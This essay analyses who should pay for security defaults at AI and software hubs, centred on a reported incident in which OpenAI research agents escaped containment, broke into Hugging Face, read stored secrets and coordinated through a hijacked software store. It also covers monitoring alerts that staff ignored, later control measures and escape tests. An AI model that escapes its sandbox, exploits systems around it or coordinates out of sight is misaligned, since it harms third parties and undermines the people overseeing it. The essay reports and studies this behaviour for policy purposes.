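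Labs bear some of the burden of hubs' defaults when their agents can't complete a job, and they also pay to contain those agents. After the July intrusion, OpenAI planned tighter network controls across its research systems, regular automated security tests, and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, puts the cost of the incident to OpenAI in the millions of dollars. OpenAI would have needed much of this work even if every hub had excellent defaults, because its agents also broke into its own network.

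### How much of the traffic comes from agents?

Hubs also pay to serve automated visitors, including those not seeking restricted data. The best-known figures are for crawlers and come from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation reported, in a statement reproduced in The Signpost (2025), that demand for its images and other media had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting images for AI models. Bots generated 65% of its most expensive traffic.

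The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains why a crawler's request tends to cost more to serve than a person's. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres around the world, which can often answer people's requests because people mostly want the same pages. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from one of the two main data centres.

Research repositories have reported similar trouble with crawlers. Shearer and Walk (2025), in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, surveyed members of COAR, an international association of repositories. More than 90% of the 66 that replied had encountered aggressive bots, which slowed some systems and crashed others, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. Repositories that had problems with bots were probably more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.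 It could also be higher, because some sites don't notice the problem until it is severe. Museums Association's *AI scraper bots are disrupting online collections, report finds* (2025) describes institutions that learned of the growth in bot traffic only when it took their collections offline.

GitHub said in April 2026 that it had started a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale, mainly because software work done with agents had risen sharply since late December. Monthly totals peaked at 90 million merged pull requests and 1.4 billion commits, or saved changes, including work that people did themselves.

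Agents doing this kind of work can use more of a hub's resources per action than a crawler, because they change things as well as read them. One pull request may involve file storage, permission checks, search, notifications and automated tests. But agents didn't cause every problem in the statement. GitHub blamed a 27 April outage of its search system on a probable botnet attack, in which someone directs many hijacked computers at one target.

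It is less clear how much package registry traffic comes from agents. OpenSSF's September statement attributes yearly download growth of 30 to 50% mostly to coding agents. A year earlier, the registries had put more emphasis on companies' automated builds and security scanners, which often download the same package repeatedly instead of keeping a copy. The two explanations overlap, since an agent that changes code may set off a new build, and neither statement gives a breakdown.

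All of these figures measure load. A hub can't use them to show that a gate or a narrower token is worth having, but load does affect how much work protection takes. OpenSSF expects three to five times as many new package versions because AI will find more flaws for maintainers to fix, and a hub that scans every upload will have to scan all of them.

COAR's later advice, *Dealing with AI Bots*, warns of the "fine line" between keeping a repository running and keeping it open to legitimate programs. Slowing heavy visitors is usually a better response to load than blocking them, because they still finish their jobs.

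### The cost of leaving protections off

Many of the people at risk from a weak default have never used Hugging Face. Ayrey found that when the team could identify the owner of a working cloud or database key, it was always someone other than the dataset's publisher. In one case, somebody pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's Amazon key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public collection of chat logs, which other people copied about 18 times. The company had no setting on Hugging Face that could have prevented this.

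The scan found 742 working OpenAI keys and 26 working Anthropic keys. As a rough estimate, if each belonged to an account with the default spending limit of $100 a month, thieves could cost the owners $76,800 a month, or about $920,000 a year.

Ayrey calls this figure a minimum because some of the accounts probably have much higher limits. It refers to what thieves could spend, which may be far more than they have spent. The team didn't use the keys, so it couldn't check how much credit the accounts had left. The figure also leaves out databases and cloud storage, where the losses could be much larger and harder to price.

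Weak protection harms hubs too. Hugging Face had to make repairs after the July intrusion. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the hub's community could build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had not agreed. The request equals about two-thirds of the hub's implied yearly revenue, but it was for future defences and doesn't measure what the break-in cost.

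### How many leaks must a default prevent?

One way to judge a protective default is to compare the time it takes with the time it saves. GitHub's 2023 announcement *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* reports that developers had prevented 17,000 potential leaks, saving more than 95,000 hours of cancelling keys, replacing them and cleaning up. That is about 5.6 hours per leak.

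Suppose a new default takes two minutes from each of a million users.

- The users lose 2 million minutes, or about 33,300 hours.
- At 5.6 hours saved for each leak, the default breaks even at about 6,000 prevented leaks, or one for every 170 users.

The result depends heavily on the 5.6-hour figure, GitHub's own estimate for a product it sells. The announcement doesn't explain how GitHub reached it. The developers worked for customers of its paid security package, and a large company may have a long procedure for replacing a key, while a student might do it in ten minutes. If every leak took ten minutes to fix, the default would have to prevent 200,000 of them.

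The sum also leaves out stolen money, lost privacy and harm to people who don't use the hub, all of which would make the default look better. It leaves out costs of the default itself too, namely the hub's spending and any jobs that fail because of it. And it counts cleanup time saved for every leak, although many owners never find out about theirs. For those leaks, the default saves no cleanup time but may prevent years of exposure.

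Even so, the benefits of GitHub's block on uploaded keys probably easily justify the interruptions. The 39 million secrets leaked on GitHub in 2024 equal about one for every five users it had the following year, and the block interrupts only people whose uploads appear to contain a key. A default that repeatedly interrupts everyone is harder to justify. If a million users had to spend ten more seconds logging in each week, the hub would have to prevent about 26,000 leaks a year to break even on time alone.

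### Security as a paid feature

Hugging Face sells some of its protections. Its *Billing* says the company makes its money from advanced features and computing power. According to its *Team & Enterprise plans*, organisations on the free plan don't get audit logs, controls for managing members' tokens, or resource groups, which limit the repositories each member can reach. Only the Enterprise plans let an organisation revoke its members' tokens.

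Hugging Face's Team plan costs $20 per user a month and its Enterprise plan starts at $50, according to its documentation. A research group of ten would pay $2,400 a year for logs, or at least $6,000 if it also wanted to revoke tokens. Logs are more widely available than in 2024, when only Enterprise customers had them, but the price is still high for a small charity or a student project.

GitHub blocks keys for free in public repositories. But according to its *About push protection*, switching on blocking for a whole repository requires Secret Protection, a product GitHub sells to owners of private repositories. Fewer people can read a key in a private repository, so it is less exposed until an intruder copies the repository, as OpenAI's agents did with four of Hugging Face's.

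Hugging Face has a reasonable case for charging extra for security. Paying organisations support a service that millions of people use for free, and a company with hundreds of employees needs controls that would be no use to somebody working alone. If Hugging Face dropped the charge, as CISA would like, it would have to earn more from computing or storage, or spend less on the free service.

Users with the most sensitive data cannot always afford paid protection. A hospital research group might keep patient recordings under a free account while an advertising firm with nothing sensitive buys an Enterprise plan. Paying customers also depend on the security of free accounts. If a thief uses a leaked token from a free account to alter a popular model, the companies that download the model are at risk however much they pay the hub. Charging for protection also gives a hub a commercial reason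 to keep its free version less secure than it could be.

It would be better to divide the features by who benefits. Single sign-on and a choice of storage region mainly help the organisation that buys them, so a hub can fairly charge for them. Revoking leaked tokens, which Hugging Face does automatically only for Enterprise organisations, also protects people outside the organisation and should be free. Logs fall in between because they cost money to store, so a hub could keep a few months of them for everyone and charge for longer storage.

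### Who could pay for free protection?

Commercial hubs can pay most of the cost of protective defaults themselves. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face may soon belong to Nvidia. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the company's infrastructure and engineers could help improve the platform's reliability and safety. Nvidia can certainly afford to make more protections free, but Huang did not promise that it would.

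Nonprofit hubs need outside funding. In September 2025, the organisations behind PyPI and several other registries published a joint statement, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). They said that a few donors and companies pay most of the costs, while the businesses that use the registries most heavily usually pay nothing. Some businesses also distribute their own commercial software through the registries. The organisations proposed partnerships based on how much a company uses the registries, paid access for very heavy users, and extra services such as usage statistics. Individuals and ordinary users would keep free access.

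In May 2026 the registries formed a working group to develop funding models and, according to the Rust Foundation (2026), to share information about attacks. In September, large companies responded with a pledge, published by OpenSSF, that they "intend to participate" in paid schemes as enterprise customers. *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) lists GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype among the signatories. Some of them run registries themselves and so know the costs well, but their pledge will matter only if they turn it into regular payments.

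In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS said the money would help open-source projects cope with a surge of AI-assisted reports of security flaws, which is a different problem from weak defaults at hubs. But Alpha-Omega, one of the two bodies managing the money, has paid for security staff, development work and audits at registries since 2022, so there is already a way to fund better defaults.

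Grants work well for building a protection, such as a new type of token. They are less suitable for running it, because grants end but a hub must keep answering support requests. If a registry makes a protection mandatory and then loses the person who handles account recovery, its users are worse off than if it had waited.

Usage charges would bring in money as long as the traffic continues. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) calls for commercial users to become paying customers, though it acknowledges that charging per download is tempting. Such a charge would probably be awkward because each download costs so little. OpenSSF expects registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, at a cost of millions of dollars. If the cost were $10 million, a million downloads would cost one dollar, and collecting payment from small users would cost more than it raised.

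Much of the security work comes from uploads, since staff have to examine a malicious package even if nobody downloads it. A yearly subscription for large companies would therefore suit a package registry better than a charge per download. Hugging Face is different because its models can be very large files. It already sells higher rate limits on requests.

In *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, Seldo (2026) also proposes passing some of the money on to maintainers. Seldo argues that thirty years of voluntary schemes have failed because asking for donations doesn't scale, while companies already pay firms such as Docker and Sonatype for registry-related services. If registries charged companies and automatically shared the income, volunteer maintainers could receive some money for the time they spend complying with security rules. Maintainers of small but important packages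 might still receive very little if the shares were based on downloads.

Hubs should base any charge for heavy automated use on traffic, because they can't reliably tell an agent from any other program. A high free allowance would protect most independent researchers, although some operators would split their requests among several free accounts to stay below it. Hubs would also need a spending limit that only the account's owner can raise, in person. Otherwise, an agent using a stolen token could run up charges that the owner would have to pay.

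## How do defaults divide responsibility between AI labs and hubs?

Charges for heavy use could pay for a hub's everyday protections, but somebody also has to bear the loss when an agent gets past them. Who bears it affects how careful labs and hubs will be. A lab that must pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to contain those agents, while a hub that can count on full compensation has less reason to improve its defaults.

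### When both sides can take care

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that person will then take any precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents. If a lab could have stopped a straying agent by ending one test, while the hub would have had to rebuild its servers to keep the agent out, the lab should pay.

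The principle is harder to apply when both sides can help prevent harm. This is usually true of agents and hubs, because a lab can contain its agents and a hub can limit what any intruder reaches. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

Suppose a break-in would cost a hub 1,000, careful containment would cost the lab 20, and good defaults would cost the hub 15. The chances below are invented.

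| Who takes care | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the lab | 3% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Only the hub | 4% | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Both | 1% | 10 | 35 | 45 |

The total cost is lowest when both the lab and the hub take care. If the law makes the lab pay for every break-in, the lab takes care, but the hub gains nothing by spending 15 on precautions, so it doesn't, and the total is 50. If the hub bears every loss, it takes care but the lab doesn't, and the total is 55.

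Splitting the loss equally doesn't solve the problem. When the hub is already careful, the lab's care cuts the expected loss from 40 to 10. The lab would save half of that reduction, or 15, by spending 20, so it wouldn't take care. When the lab is careful, the hub would save 10 by spending 15, so it wouldn't either. For both to take care, the lab would have to bear more than two-thirds of the loss and the hub more than three-quarters, which is impossible because those shares add up to more than the whole loss.

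A negligence rule works better. The lab pays if it didn't take reasonable care, and otherwise the hub bears its own loss. The lab then spends 20 to avoid an expected bill of at least 40. The hub knows that a careful lab won't have to pay, so it spends 15 to cut its own expected loss from 30 to 10. Both would also take care if the law made the lab pay for every break-in unless the hub was careless.

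These two rules differ in who bears the remaining expected loss of 10. Shavell showed that this affects how often people do risky things. Under the negligence rule, a careful lab that runs 50 such tests leaves hubs with an expected loss of 500 and pays none of it, so it may run more tests than are worth the risk. That is a good reason to make labs pay even when they were careful, at least for tests of hacking ability with the safeguards off.

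The example leaves out losses to patients and others whose data the hub holds. Neither company has to count those losses unless the people affected can make a claim.

### What labs know and control

Labs create the risk from straying agents, since they choose the model, the task and the safeguards. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 its models had never solved, which made up only 22% of the test. OpenAI, unlike Hugging Face, could have removed those tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to give up.

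OpenAI's training had also encouraged the behaviour. Models had sometimes earned rewards for solving a task by probing or exploiting the systems around them, and this probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

A lab can also stop a run, and OpenAI had several chances to do so. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, the software store they were using as a message board. It took that copy of Artifactory offline and resumed hacking tests two days later. The company accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

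OpenAI may have received even earlier warnings. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes part of a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about how the company monitored models during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time. If that is right, it would support the claim that OpenAI was careless.

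Containment also has the advantage of protecting every possible target at once. If the lab in the example threatened ten hubs, the hubs would together have to spend 150 on good defaults, while the lab could still contain its agents for 20.

### What hubs know and control

Hubs know their own systems. OpenAI could not have known what a Hugging Face worker could reach, or how widely the hub's internal credentials worked. Hubs also face attackers whom no lab controls.

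CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

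This strongly supports secure defaults, because it suggests that a hub can stop most criminals with measures people already understand. It is weaker evidence about attacks the agency hasn't seen, including those by the most capable models.

The UK AI Security Institute tested two such models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute had hardened the target, a simulated company network, and planted no way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July intrusion, never succeeded.

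The models had some advantages an intruder might not have. They ran without safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Staff responding to alerts within minutes might have stopped them. Still, a hub shouldn't expect hardening alone to keep out a leading lab's strongest model.

Together, the British findings suggest that hubs should handle ordinary criminals while labs contain their own most capable agents. That division may not last long. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that many people think openly available models are only three to six months behind the best closed ones, and once a model is free to download, no lab can stop it from running.

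Suppose that, in the example, good defaults also saved the hub another 30 in losses to criminals. Spending 15 on them would then pay for itself whatever happened with the lab. The law could make the lab bear the whole loss from its own agents, and both the lab and the hub would still take care.

In practice, each precaution can go to the side that can take it more cheaply.

| Precaution | Who should take it | Reason |
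|---|---|---|
| Keep a test off the internet | Lab | It controls the test's network |
| Stop a straying agent | Lab | A hub can only block the agent, which may then go elsewhere |
| Revoke leaked hub tokens | Hub | It issued them and can identify their owners |
| Limit what an uploaded file can do | Hub | It controls the servers that open the file |
| Trace an agent to its operator | Both | The lab has to sign requests and the hub has to check the signatures |

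### What the labs changed

OpenAI at first treated the July intrusion mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. This explanation puts more of the responsibility on how OpenAI trains its models.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Its August report set a new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the staff who received the June alert let the test continue, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the earlier warning.

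eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The new controls did not prevent another escape. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment in September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, apparently because of the same event.

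Since then, OpenAI has moved frontier training offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new setup before training resumed. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine a program, and found new paths to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to find these flaws than for a hub to discover them during an intrusion. But the results also suggest that a hub shouldn't assume a lab's containment will hold.

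OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, set out protections for each stage from research to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one of these protections automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds and stops the model if the system itself fails.

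The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene. A faster switch would have made no difference in June, because the staff on call chose not to use the one they had. The automatic stop is therefore the more important change for hubs, provided that the monitoring detects the connection.

Anthropic went further in one respect by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, when it reported Claude's unintended actions on real websites. This protects hubs, but it also means the company can't test how its agents behave on the real internet before customers use them there.

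All these commitments are voluntary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If outsiders could read those documents, a hub would have some basis for judging how careful a lab had been.

### How commercial models refused to help

Safeguards at one lab can make it harder for a hub to defend itself against another lab's agents. During its July investigation, Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruder's commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work.

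The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and Hugging Face said the safeguards couldn't distinguish its investigators from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would normally have taken days.

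Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test, before they need it, a capable model that they can run themselves. It did not argue that labs should remove their safeguards. Its advice is sensible for a company with its expertise and equipment, but a package registry with three staff will find it harder to follow.

Labs could reduce this burden by verifying hubs' security teams in advance and allowing them to submit attack records. Verification during an emergency would be slow, and attackers would pretend to be investigators. In the example, if refusals raised the hub's cost of care from 15 to 21, the total cost would be 51 if both sides were careful, compared with 50 if only the lab were. A lab that makes defence more expensive can therefore make some good defaults not worth having.

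### Who has asked for compensation?

Hugging Face apologised to its users for the disruption and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It does not seem to have sued OpenAI. Instead, its chief executive, Delangue, asked for complete records of what the agents did, as well as the computing power. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* says he treated the intrusion as a problem for the whole field, and notes that some security researchers blamed a badly configured test.

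*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as of 27 July, OpenAI had not agreed to release the records. OpenAI later met part of the request for records through its technical report and the transcripts it showed Wijk and colleagues. Neither company appears to have announced any compensation.

A hub may have commercial reasons not to sue. Hugging Face depends on AI companies to publish models and buy its services, and OpenAI was already a customer. A lab that doesn't expect to be sued may act as if the hub has to bear the whole loss, which weakens the incentives in the example.

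On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

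State governments are also investigating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed evidence from OpenAI in August. Attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents. These inquiries could reveal more about what OpenAI's staff knew than the lawsuit could, because they don't depend on LASST's right to sue.

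### Intent and negligence in American law

The CFAA, the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It clearly covers a thief who tells an agent to copy private repositories. It applies less clearly to a lab whose agents stray. OpenAI's staff, for example, did not direct the intrusion and didn't know about it for several days. The Act lets some victims sue, but not for the negligent design of software.

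LASST relies on a similar California law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. It claims that OpenAI's staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth. The group points to OpenAI's decision to turn off safeguards and give agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. The June alert may be better evidence, but it showed activity inside OpenAI's network, and a court might not accept it as proof that staff knew about a later attack on Hugging Face.

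Since January 2026, another California law has barred companies, including AI labs, from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But LASST still has to prove that the defendant had the knowledge the hacking law requires, and the new law lets the defendant argue that someone else was partly at fault.

LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss itself, since it doesn't own the computers that the agents entered. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can count as a loss under the same unfair competition law. That helps LASST, but the court hearing its case could still dismiss it without deciding who was responsible for the break-in.

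Negligence would probably be a more natural claim for Hugging Face. The company wouldn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended or knew about the intrusion, only that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell short and caused a loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested a test much like the example's arithmetic, in which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Real cases rarely have such clear numbers. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which might exclude some of Hugging Face's clean-up costs.

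If a negligence claim succeeded, California's courts would divide the damages according to fault. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million and a jury gave it 20% of the blame for leaving its internal credentials too broad, it would recover $8 million. Unlike a fixed split, dividing damages by fault gives both sides a reason to take care, because a hub with good protections can reduce its share of the blame to zero. A jury might use voluntary guidance, such as Cable and Steindler's security levels for package repositories, to decide what reasonable care means for a hub.

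### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker must pay for certain kinds of harm from a defective product even without proof that the maker was negligent.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so it wouldn't help Hugging Face. They can claim for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. If a defective agent deleted somebody's private photographs from a hub, that person might have a claim. If an agent copied a patient's recording, the patient couldn't claim under the Directive, because a loss of privacy isn't enough on its own. They would have to use data protection law, which might let them claim against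 the hub or the hospital as well as the lab.

The research model behind most of the July intrusion would probably fall outside the Directive because OpenAI used it only for internal research. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that Europe's rules may not cover that model. Models under test can be more dangerous than released ones, but product law mainly covers what a company supplies to others.

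Under the Directive, a maker also can't reduce the compensation it owes an injured person by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. If a lab's defective agent destroyed someone's data, the lab would owe the same amount however weak the hub's defaults were, although it might be able to recover some of the money from the hub later. Compensation can fall only if the injured person was at fault. This rule suits individual users, who shouldn't have to work out which of two companies was more careless.

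### Does a weak default excuse an intruder's operator?

A weak default doesn't give anyone permission to break in. The users who left 14 keys in a public dataset had not invited strangers into their accounts, and a software flaw doesn't entitle an agent to run commands on a hub's servers. The hub's carelessness may reduce the damages it can recover, but it doesn't make the intrusion lawful.

Defaults affect what counts as an intrusion. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court treated access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a "gates-up-or-down" question: a person either may or may not enter a given part of a computer system. The following year, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit concluded that copying web pages open to everyone was probably not access "without authorization".

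If a hub publishes new datasets without a gate, an agent's download of one probably breaks no hacking law, even if the owner meant to share it only with colleagues. Using a stranger's token to get past a manual gate is much harder to defend legally. The law is less clear when approval is automatic, because an agent that enters false details has broken the rules but the hub has let it in. A stricter default can therefore strengthen an owner's legal claim even when the gate is fairly easy to get around.

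### Would strong defaults let labs relax?

Labs might respond to better defences by spending less on containment. In the example, the lab's care prevents an expected loss of 70 when the hub is careless but only 30 when the hub is careful. A lab that has to pay for the whole loss will still spend 20 to prevent 30, but a lab that pays for only half won't, because it would save only 15. Hubs can therefore improve their defaults without much risk that labs will cut containment, provided that the law makes labs pay for most of the loss.

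Nobody seems to have measured whether labs behave this way, but they have other reasons to contain their agents. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems. Bot Mutiny also mentions an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. A lab that relied on Hugging Face's defaults would still be responsible for what its agents did elsewhere.

A hub could make a similar mistake by relying on labs' promises. Criminals' agents have no lab to contain them, so a hub needs its protections even if every lab keeps its promises.

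Hubs and labs can divide responsibility by contract before courts rule on it. Many labs are customers of hubs, and a hub's terms could require them to provide an emergency contact, report an escaped agent within hours and pay for the clean-up. A small hub may not have the bargaining power to insist on payment, but a lab loses little by agreeing to the other two.
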